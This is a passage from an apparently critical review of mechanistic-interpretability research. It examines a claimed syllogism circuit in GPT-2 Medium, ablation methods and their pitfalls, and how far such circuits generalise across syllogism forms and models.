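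Kim and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen heads, although Merullo and colleagues showed that one is practical in GPT-2 Medium. They studied prompts that list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one of them. When they stopped three specific heads from attending to the question, the model's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9% over three draws.

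The paper reports that 90 prompts are enough for statistically significant patching results at the 5% level. If the researchers applied that threshold to each of 384 heads separately, about 19 would pass by chance if none had any effect. Several methods agree on heads such as 11.10 and 19.1, which is more persuasive than the significance level.

The description of the sufficiency test contains an inconsistency. In words, Kim and colleagues keep every head outside the circuit ablated while they add the circuit's heads back. Their formula for the model at step *j* is

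$$\mathcal{M} \setminus (\mathcal{H} \setminus H_j)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the full model, $\mathcal{H}$ the circuit's heads and $H_j$ the heads restored so far. Taken literally, the formula removes only those circuit heads that the researchers have yet to restore, and leaves all the others running. At the last step nothing is missing, so performance would return to normal for any set of heads at all, and the test would be worthless. But in an experiment with real words, performance did not fully return, which could not happen under the literal formula. They probably ran the test they describe in words, and the formula is a mistake.

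The researchers also tested the circuit on prompts that used numbers instead of letters, and on prompts that replaced "All ... are" with equivalent wording such as "Each ... is". The circuit remained necessary and sufficient in both cases, so the heads are not tied to capital letters or to the exact word "all". The logit-lens result covered only letters. Neither change affects which terms recur or where they appear in the sentence.

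### The name-finding circuit in the same model

The syllogism circuit closely resembles the one that Wang and colleagues found for sentences such as "After Alice and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". In both, some heads detect a repeated token at its second occurrence, others use this to keep the token out of the answer, and later heads copy what remains. Merullo and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' search in GPT-2 Medium, so the two circuits can be compared head by head.

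| Step | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, GPT-2 Medium | Letter syllogism, GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Duplicate-token and induction heads | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 |
| Work against the repeated token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 11.10 |
| Copy the answer | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 15.14, 16.15, 18.5 and others | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 |
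| Lower a token's score at the end | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Head labels mean something only within one model. The 11.10 in the GPT-2 small column has no connection with the 11.10 in GPT-2 Medium.

In GPT-2 Medium, heads 15.14 and 19.1 take part in both the name task and the syllogism. On the name task, 19.1 attends to the second "Tom" and lowers its score, and Merullo and colleagues found that this head contributed more to the logit difference than any other. On the syllogism, it attends to the second B and to A, the two letters that occur twice. This pattern fits a head that lowers the scores of repeated tokens better than one that deals specifically with the middle term, since the latter would not be expected to attend to A.

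Merullo and colleagues also showed that head 19.1 can work where there is no repetition to detect. On the coloured-objects prompts it normally attends mostly to the first token, which often means that a head is inactive. When they forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, the model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. So 19.1 seems to make the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. If there is any inference in the syllogism circuit, it must lie in how the model determines what 19.1 and 11.10 attend to, and the repetition of the letters would be enough to explain that.

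The suppressing heads work differently in the two tasks. On the name task, the heads in the second row of the table mainly redirect attention by changing the queries of the later copying heads, so that those heads attend less to "Tom" and more to "Alice". In Kim and colleagues' account of the syllogism, head 11.10 writes a signal against B at C's position. Their mechanism therefore differs from the name circuit, although the two share some parts and the same general strategy.

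Another result from the name task raises a doubt about how the syllogism circuit works. Wang and colleagues found that the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small send two signals, one about which name recurred and one about where it first occurred. The position signal mattered more. Patching the suppressing heads reduced the logit difference, and altering only the position signal from the duplicate-detecting heads produced at least 88% of that reduction. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of it.

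Because the first B is always the fourth token in the letter syllogisms, a signal meaning "ignore the fourth token" would be the same in every prompt. The all-term corruption could not reveal it, and replacing a head's output with its average over these prompts would not remove it. Kim and colleagues rely on the fixed positions to make sure their search for movers measures the content heads carry rather than changes in where they attend.

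If head 11.10 sends a signal against B in particular, and later heads carry it to the end, then 11.10 should have a high score under the all-term corruption, but it isn't among the nine heads that passed the threshold. Its effect there may be too small, or part of its signal may concern a position rather than a letter. Prompts with the premises in either order, or after an introductory sentence of varying length, would help decide between these explanations.

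### A rule that gives the same answers

Kim and colleagues say that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that are transferable and independent of content. They also describe the circuit as error correction rather than the application of abstract rules, which is in slight tension with the first claim.

The evidence suggests that the circuit works independently of content, at least for letters and numbers. But a rule about repeated tokens would also work for any letters, numbers or names, just as a rule of logic would. Content independence therefore doesn't show whether the circuit does more than output the term mentioned only once.

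That rule gives the right answer on all 90 prompts. It also explains the results of the middle-term corruption. When D replaces the second B, the letters B, C and D each occur once, so the rule no longer favours C over B. The logit difference should then fall, as it should if the model were following the logic. The fourteen other valid forms that Kim and colleagues tested do not distinguish the two explanations either, because in all of them the predicate term occurs only once before the gap.

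The description of the four phases mentions no quantifier, only heads that match, suppress and copy letters. This doesn't prove that the model ignores "all", since neither corruption changes that word. But repetition and position are enough to describe everything the experiments found, so on present evidence they give the simpler reading of the circuit. "Error correction" is a fair name for it, because the error is repeating the first premise, and the circuit suppresses the letter that would be repeated.

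### Prompts that would separate the two readings

Wang and colleagues ran an example of the kind of test that is needed. They had concluded that GPT-2 small relies on detecting duplicate names, so they added a sentence that repeated the right name. In the example about the salt, the added sentence would mention Alice before Tom passes it. The right answer is still "Alice", but now both names have occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. As a control, they made the extra sentence repeat the wrong name instead. The error rate was then only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

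The result confirms that duplicate detection matters. But the rule does not fully explain the model's choices, even for names, because the model still preferred the correct name about three times out of four when the rule could not tell the names apart.

The same approach would work for syllogisms. In this table, each prompt ends with "Therefore, all A are":

| Premises | Does C follow? | Does B follow? | Term mentioned once |
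|---|---|---|---|
| All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes | C |
| All E are C. All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes | E |
| All A are B. All C are B. | No | Yes | C |
| All A are B. Some B are C. | No | Yes | C |
| All A are B. No B are C. | No | Yes | C |

The second row corresponds to the added remark about Alice. C is still the correct answer, but it now appears twice, so a mechanism that only penalises repetition should favour C over B much less. A control with "All E are B" in place of "All E are C" would add the same number of words without repeating the answer.

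The other prompts keep C as the letter mentioned once but make it an invalid conclusion. Since B still follows, a model that tracked the logic should give B a higher logit than C, making the logit difference negative. If the difference stayed positive, the model would be drawing a conclusion the premises do not support.

However, a preference for B on "All A are B. All C are B" would be hard to interpret. The second B now comes at the end of its premise, with no later letter at which head 11.10 could act. The circuit might fail to suppress B only because the word order has changed, and the model would then give a logically acceptable answer for a reason unrelated to logic.

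Changing "All B are C" to "Some B are C" avoids this difficulty, because every letter stays where it was. Even then, the model might favour C less merely because the word "some" in the premise does not match the "all" in the conclusion. A stricter comparison would use both words in both prompts:

> Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are
>
> All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are

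C follows in the upper prompt but not in the lower one, where the B's that are C need not include any A's. The prompts differ only in the places of the two quantifiers. The comparison is slightly biased against finding sensitivity to logic, because the upper prompt's first premise matches the wording of the conclusion more closely, which pushes the model more strongly toward repeating B. If GPT-2 Medium still gave C a clearly larger lead in the upper prompt, the "mentioned once" rule could not explain it. Patching heads between the two prompts would then show whether the difference depends on the heads already found or on others that both of the original corruptions missed.

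## When ablation gives a misleading answer

New prompts can help show what a set of heads computes, but the claim that a model needs those heads rests on ablation, which can underestimate or overestimate a head's importance. Removing an important head may change little because another head takes over. Ablation may also ruin the answer when the head contributes nothing specific to the task, because the value that replaces the head's output disrupts later layers.

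### When other components take over

Some of the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small have backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues identified these backup heads, which are largely inactive in an ordinary run but start to copy the name once an experimenter ablates the main copying heads. The fall in performance then understates how much the main heads contribute. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation for whole layers as well as heads, and named it the Hydra effect.

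Some recovery after an ablation can occur without any backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final vector to a standard size, so if an ablation shortens that vector, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Suppose C leads B by 3 logits and one head contributes half of that lead. Removing the head should leave a lead of 1.5. But if the removal also shortens the vector by 20%, the rescaling multiplies the remaining lead by 1.25, to about 1.9. The measured fall is then only 1.1 logits, which understates the head's contribution of 1.5.

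The usual way to account for backups is to ablate several components together. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example from the name task in GPT-2 small, where testing three connections one at a time would have made all of them seem unimportant. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. When any one was removed, the model still preferred the right name at least 99.8% of the time, but when any two were removed, it did so only about 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

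This result is odd because the three connections form a chain. Cutting one already blocks the route, so the further damage from cutting a second must have another cause.

Joint ablation also requires a good guess about which components to combine. GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads make 73,536 pairs and more than nine million sets of three. Removing more heads at once makes the model more likely to break for reasons unrelated to the task.

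### Damage that says little about the task

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model, answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right letter's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 selected neurons reduced the lead by 24%.

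Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had taken on other questions about capitals, and the lead hardly changed, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant that later layers depended on, but nothing suggested that the neurons held any information about Paris.

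A similar doubt applies to a claimed "language network" in language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that setting them to zero harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that this method tends to select outliers with very large activations, and that merely storing those outliers with less precision can make a model fail badly. The damage may therefore come from ablating the outliers rather than a language network. Hanna and colleagues offer this explanation without an experiment; a direct test would be to repeat the ablation with the outliers excluded from the selected neurons. The selected neurons also predicted brain data better than random neurons did, which the objection does not obviously explain.

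Ablation can replace a component's output with values from another prompt instead of zeros, but either replacement can disrupt the answer without showing what the component contributes.

Yavuz's second study illustrates the problem. It follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the answer to the first step. Yavuz wrote similar questions for three smaller models, selected 12 neurons for each question, and gave them the values they take when the model answers the first step alone. The models then preferred the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, and never did so when the neurons were chosen at random. Much of this effect came from damage to the right answer rather than transfer of the first-step answer, because inserting values from an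 unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's lead, typically 85% to 92%.

The random-neuron control did not reveal the problem in either study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a harder comparison. They extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then compared removing a task's own circuit with removing a random set of the same size and mix of components. Removing the task's own circuit usually did more damage, with Boolean logic as the main exception. But when they instead removed circuits found for *other* tasks, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. Removing a circuit can therefore do much more damage than removing random components even if the model uses that circuit for almost every task.

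### Scores that move with the method

Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the form of the ablation, and that a good average score can hide failures on individual prompts (cited in Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*).

The choice of replacement value also affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran an automatic search that discards connections whose removal barely changes the output. On the name task, with the same threshold, the search kept an average of 353 connections when it replaced discarded ones with values from other prompts, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5% against 90.75%. Chen and colleagues also varied the order in which the search visited the heads within a layer, which should not matter because heads are numbered arbitrarily.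 Even with values from other prompts, only 174 of the 608 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

Experimenters must also choose which of a head's connections to keep. They might keep all of head 11.10's outgoing connections, or only those that the proposed mechanism uses. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A test that keeps them all may support a list of components, but it is weak evidence for a diagram of how those components work together.

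### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. The syllogism circuit is an example of the second problem, because it can be read as performing inference or as preferring the letter mentioned once.

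Chen and colleagues found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero, and removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. By the usual standards, each circuit was both sufficient and necessary, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined connections.

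The circuits are less independent than that percentage suggests. With the first circuit removed, the model still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet it does no better than guessing. Either the remaining connections interfere with one another, or the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the latter. When they kept only connections common to many circuits, 11 were enough for over 90% accuracy, and the three through head 10.7 alone gave 86.7%.

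Those three connections suggest how such a small circuit can succeed. They supply what head 10.7 copies, but nothing to the part of the head that decides where to attend, so the head should attend evenly to the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it reads. With even attention, it would lower the score of a name that occurs twice about twice as much as that of a name that occurs once, so the correct name would score higher. If this is right, the smallest known circuit for the name task does little more than count repetitions.

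Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. When they separated the prompts by the order of the two names and searched within each group, they found accurate circuits without it. Before they split the prompts, the core looked essential. Removing its three connections from circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that was barred from using them found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. Whether the core looks essential therefore depends on which prompts count as a single task.

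Circuits that look different may also compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D ... A B C", and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Rare and common tokens produced visibly different circuits. But connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the procedure distinguished them.

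*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varies the choices that published circuit studies make differently, on one model and one task. Circuits of the same size differed less than random ones did (0.27 against 0.42 on its scale of instability), so the search was not choosing components at random. But the circuits agreed in function hardly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and repeated one method, while this study changed the analysis, which may account for the difference. Li and Subramani's results fit that explanation, since the method affected their circuits more than the task did. Two discovery methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, whereas one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced an overlap of 0.56.

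Rival sets of components, each able to change the answer alone, may be more common when the model is less sure. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is only suggestive. If the pattern also held for attention heads, rivals would be common for the letter syllogism, where GPT-2 Medium's average lead is probably no more than about 1.4 logits.

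Circuits are still meaningful despite these findings because, as Chen and colleagues say, the components they find do affect the answer. But the findings weaken the inference that a circuit found this way is the only one. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how swapping equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a procedure with formal guarantees of stability. A stable circuit is easier to reproduce, but stability alone does not rule out an alternative that the search did not cover.

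### Heads, neurons and directions

The answer also depends on what an experimenter counts as a component. In Li and Subramani's study, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts: typically 89% of the circuit for a single prompt belonged to the task's common circuit. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the figure was 4%. But the neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons harmed performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons did. The same models therefore seem to reuse general components or to have specialised ones, depending on the size of the components examined.

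Researchers had largely stopped analyzing models in terms of individual neurons because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. They often studied directions instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. These include the features learned by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into a few active features at a time. Several studies in 2026 argued for returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with those features.

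A direction can have a large effect even if each neuron that writes to it has only a small one. Suppose 20 neurons each raise C's logit by 0.1. Together they raise it by 2, which makes C about seven times as probable relative to B. Removing one neuron only reduces the total to 1.9, so an experimenter might well conclude that the neuron is unnecessary. Removing the direction that all 20 write to would eliminate the whole effect. Reading what each neuron writes could also show, without any ablation, that all 20 raise C's logit.

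In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study factual knowledge by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A failed search for one necessary neuron would therefore have wrongly suggested that the computation had no interpretable components.

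In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers chose the weakest activations afresh for each run of the model, so a neuron they removed in one run might be essential in the next, and the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. They also used written descriptions of neurons to simulate their activity when it was strong. The simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This is a stricter test of whether somebody understands a neuron than checking whether performance drops without it.

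Responding to an earlier Goodfire essay, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worried that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it, because neurons can have different effects in combination (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). The same applies to attention heads. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 Medium may send one signal about the letter B and another about its position, and ablating the whole head would remove both without showing which one the answer depended on.

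### The syllogism circuit under the same tests

Kim and colleagues used methods that avoid some of these problems, but their circuit has yet to face most of the tests:

| Test | Result for the circuit in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|
| Remove the circuit's heads together | Passed on letters, numbers and reworded quantifiers |
| Keep the circuit's heads and ablate the other heads | Passed on the same prompts, failed on real words with false premises |
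| Repeat with a second kind of ablation | Not faced |
| Compare with random heads | Not faced |
| Check that other tasks survive the ablation | Not faced |
| Keep only the proposed connections | Not faced |
| Search for a rival circuit | Not faced |
| Repeat with neurons or directions | Not faced |

Backup heads do little to weaken the claim of necessity, because they can only reduce a fall in performance, not cause one. They are a bigger problem for the claim of completeness, because the search would probably have missed a head that becomes active only after another fails. Kim and colleagues ablated with averages instead of zeros, which preserves a constant output and so avoids the mistake in Yavuz's first study. But they report no second kind of ablation, so it is unclear how much of the fall depends on this choice.

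Kim and colleagues tested sufficiency by restoring whole heads with all their outgoing connections, while leaving every MLP running. The successful result supports their list of heads, but it doesn't confirm the poorly supported route from head 11.10 to the final word.

The missing comparison with random heads would be easy to run. For each of the circuit's 14 heads, an experimenter could randomly pick another head from the same layer, ablate the 14 substitutes together, and repeat this 100 times. Unless ablating the real circuit reduced C's lead more than ablating nearly all of the random sets, the original result would be weak evidence that these particular heads are necessary. The 90 prompts consist of six orderings of each of 15 sets of letters, so the analysis should treat each set, not each prompt, as one observation. Running the same ablations on the name task, and on prompts that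 merely repeat letters, would show whether the damage is specific to syllogisms. Some damage to the name task is likely, because it also uses heads 15.14 and 19.1.

Yavuz's exhaustive method would also suit this circuit. Fourteen heads have 16,384 subsets, and testing them all on 90 short prompts would take about 1.5 million passes through a small model, which is practical on current hardware. The results would show which heads are dispensable and whether separate groups can each sustain C's lead. They would also help test the doubtful route from head 11.10. If 11.10 works only through the four movers that favour C, ablating it should make no further difference once those four are ablated. If C's lead still falls, 11.10 must affect the answer by another route.

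## Whether the same mechanism serves other syllogisms and other models

A circuit found with one kind of syllogism in one model could generalise in several ways. The same heads might serve other syllogisms in that model, so that removing them also worsens its performance on arguments with "some" or "no". Another model might have heads with the same role, such as lowering the score of the middle term. Or another model might use the same algorithm but implement it with different components. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes algorithmic universality, where models compute something by the same steps, from implementation universality, where their individual components specialise in the same way.

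Networks can share a general strategy but carry it out with different circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined small networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic, and found that the same principles recurred but the details varied with the random starting point. It concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained to do clock arithmetic share one overall strategy even though their circuits look different.

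Head labels do not correspond across separately trained models, so researchers have to compare heads in other ways. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in four small Pythia models, each trained with nine different random seeds. These heads emerged at around the same point in training, after about two billion tokens, but their positions in the network were less consistent.

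### Fifteen valid forms in GPT-2 Medium

Kim, Valentino and Freitas ran the ablation tests on the heads they had found for Barbara, using all fifteen forms that are valid without assuming that any term has members. They also checked whether the intact model gave C a higher logit than B on average.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient | C ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
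| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C | 0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C | 0.68 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C | 0.68 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C | 0.59 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresison | Some B are A. No C are B. | Some A are not C | 0.53 | Yes | No | Yes |
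| Ferison | Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not C | 0.53 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C | 0.43 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baroco | Some A are not B. All C are B. | Some A are not C | 0.24 | No | No | No |
| Camenes | No B are A. All C are B. | No A are C | 0.24 | No | No | No |
| Bocardo | All B are A. Some B are not C. | Some A are not C | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |
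| Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not C | 0.18 | Yes | No | No |
| Festino | Some A are B. No C are B. | Some A are not C | 0.09 | No | No | No |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C | 0.08 | No | No | No |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C | 0.04 | No | No | No |

The heads were necessary for ten forms and sufficient for five, and four forms met all three conditions. The five forms for which they were sufficient are the only five without a negative statement. The model's accuracy averaged 0.66 on those five and 0.27 on the ten with a negative premise.

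Part of this gap comes from negation. Datisi and Ferison have their letters in the same places, but Ferison has "No B are C" instead of "All B are C" and a conclusion with "not". Accuracy is 0.84 on Datisi and 0.53 on Ferison. The same kind of change lowers accuracy from 0.68 on Disamis to 0.22 on Bocardo and from 0.43 on Darii to 0.18 on Ferio, but the drop from Barbara (0.67) to Celarent (0.59) is smaller. A search that used only Barbara could not have found heads that respond to "no" or "not", because neither word appears in its prompts. In Celarent, Ferison and Fresison the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, so heads outside it probably contribute to C's lead.

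Word order matters at least as much. "Some A are B" is equivalent to "Some B are A", and "No A are B" to "No B are A", so twelve of the fifteen forms fall into groups with equivalent premises and identical conclusions:

| Logically equivalent forms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Darii, Datisi | 0.43, 0.84 |
| Celarent, Cesare | 0.59, 0.08 |
| Camestres, Camenes | 0.04, 0.24 |
| Disamis, Dimaris | 0.68, 0.68 |
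| Ferio, Festino, Ferison, Fresison | 0.18, 0.09, 0.53, 0.53 |

A model that followed the logic would score about the same across each row. GPT-2 Medium does so only for Disamis and Dimaris. In the four cases where only the first premise changes, from "A are B" to "B are A", accuracy rises by 20 to 44 percentage points. One would expect this from the circuit's premise-copying heads, since they have no earlier "A are" to match when the premise is "B are A".

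The second-figure forms (Baroco, Festino, Cesare and Camestres) have the least favourable order, because both premises end in B. All four are negative, since the second figure has no valid affirmative form. Comparing affirmative with negative forms is therefore partly a comparison of word orders.

The model's score of 0.04 on Camestres isn't quite a complete failure of reasoning. Given "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", the model nearly always prefers B, and "no A are B" does follow, because it repeats the first premise. Cesare is the clearer failure. Its first premise is "All A are B", but the model still prefers B, and the resulting conclusion, "no A are B", contradicts that premise as long as any A exists.

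These results also count against the simple rule from the letter prompts, which is to output the term mentioned once. That rule would give C in all fifteen forms, but the model prefers B more often than C in eight of them. GPT-2 Medium's answer depends on where the letters appear in a way that neither the rule nor the logic requires.

The ablation results also do not establish that the heads do the same thing in every form. In Dimaris, C comes before the second B, so B has occurred only once when the model processes C. Head 11.10 therefore cannot suppress a repeated B from C's position, which is its supposed role in Barbara. The circuit still passes both tests on Dimaris. Either the heads work together differently there, or the suppression step contributes little and the heads that copy letters to the end account for most of the circuit's performance.

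### Whether to count the forms the model gets wrong

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model's accuracy is at least 60%. Some restriction of this kind is fair, because a model that can't do a task performs no successful computation for a circuit to explain. The model's failures on Cesare don't refute an account of how it completes Barbara.

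The conclusion depends on the choice of a 60% accuracy threshold. Celarent, for which the circuit is not sufficient, just misses it at 59%. If that accuracy comes from 90 prompts, the number used in the other experiments, the model answered 53 correctly, and one more correct answer would have brought Celarent to 60% and made the conclusion false. With a threshold of 50%, the level of chance, seven forms would qualify and the circuit would be sufficient for only four of them. A threshold fixed before the results were known would be convincing, but the paper gives no independent reason for this one.

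Accuracy on a task is an unreliable criterion because it depends on the prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) excludes GPT-2 small from its comparison of name-finding circuits because the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. On the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the model did so more than 99% of the time.

Darii suggests that the results are better described by saying the circuit is sufficient for the affirmative forms. The model gets Darii wrong more often than not, but the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for it. This is possible because a sufficient circuit only has to reproduce the intact model's average logit difference, which for Darii favours B. Removing the heads shifts the model further towards B, so the heads seem to favour C in Darii much as they do in Barbara, but are outweighed by a stronger effect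 towards B. The circuit can therefore operate without high accuracy. This description fits all fifteen results without an accuracy threshold, though it too is a pattern noticed afterwards and needs testing on new prompts.

Darii has the same letters in the same places as Barbara and differs only in having "some" instead of "all" in the first premise and the conclusion. Both forms are valid, yet accuracy drops from 0.67 for Barbara to 0.43 for Darii. The model's answer therefore depends on the quantifier even when changing it leaves the argument valid.

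All these tests take a circuit found on Barbara and try it on other forms. Testing in the reverse direction can give a different result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a name circuit found on sentences that mention the right name first had a faithfulness of only 0.54 on sentences that mention it second, while a circuit found on the second kind of sentence scored 0.93 on the first kind. Finding out whether Barbara and Datisi share a circuit would require searching for one on Datisi and testing it on Barbara as well.

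### Other sizes and other families

Kim and colleagues extended their analysis to the three other sizes of GPT-2, Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 Medium. For these models they present patching maps, which show where restoring clean activity changes the answer, and a logit-lens table for one suppressing head. They report the full ablation test only for the original GPT-2 Medium. The comparisons can therefore suggest whether other models have a head with a similar role, but they don't establish that any of those models depends on it.

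They also chose each model's suppressing head by hand, from its patching score and its place in the pattern. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so it would not be surprising if several lowered the score of whatever they attend to. A rule fixed in advance for choosing the head would make the resemblance more persuasive, as would a count of the other heads that show the same effect.

Within the GPT-2 family, the researchers found similar signs of suppression at every size. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream pattern under the all-term corruption was reversed, which they attribute to the model's low accuracy. In the larger models, more heads seemed to contribute. The researchers suspect interference from world knowledge, because GPT-2 XL did worse than the next size down on letters and better on real words. That is possible, but a model with three times as many heads might just spread the computation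 across more of them, and world knowledge has little bearing on letters.

Kim and colleagues class Pythia 1B as compatible with the mechanism, although its accuracy is 0.30, meaning it ranks B above the correct letter on 70% of prompts. A similar patching map, even one with high-scoring heads, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model produces the right letter.

Llama 3.2 1B is at the other extreme, with an accuracy of 1.00. Its consistent success would make it an excellent subject for the missing ablation test, although the test would still only be about completion. Poddar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of this model correctly classified syllogisms as valid or invalid only 51.9% of the time, slightly worse than if it had called every argument invalid. Although the two results come from different versions of the model and different prompts, they give no reason to treat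 perfect completion as a general ability to handle syllogisms.

In the Qwen models, the suppression occurs at the last token, whereas in GPT-2 Medium a later head has to carry it there. Trott treats a component's relations to other components as a separate way in which two circuits can correspond. By that criterion, the Qwen and GPT-2 mechanisms differ, even if both suppress the middle term.

The difference in layout doesn't prove a difference in algorithm either. Makou and colleagues showed this with sequence-copying circuits, and their smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same result. They could check by swapping connections between circuits in one model, but nobody can swap heads between Qwen and GPT-2 that way. Comparing those two models would need prompts on which rival algorithms would give different answers.

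The fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium is the only case where head labels carry over, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. The published maps don't show whether fine-tuning strengthened the original circuit or added another, but an experimenter could test this by ablating the same fourteen heads in both versions.

### What a test across models looks like

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison on the name task, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three rank the repeated name above the correct one. At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the correct name higher only 31.7% of the time.

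At each size, the researchers selected heads that seemed to cause this error, without assuming that the heads would have the same labels across sizes. They then kept the selection fixed and replaced the heads' outputs with averages on prompts with new names and sentence templates. This moved the logit difference towards the right name by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38, in order of size. Changing the name that these heads read also changed the name they promoted, so they were copying it.

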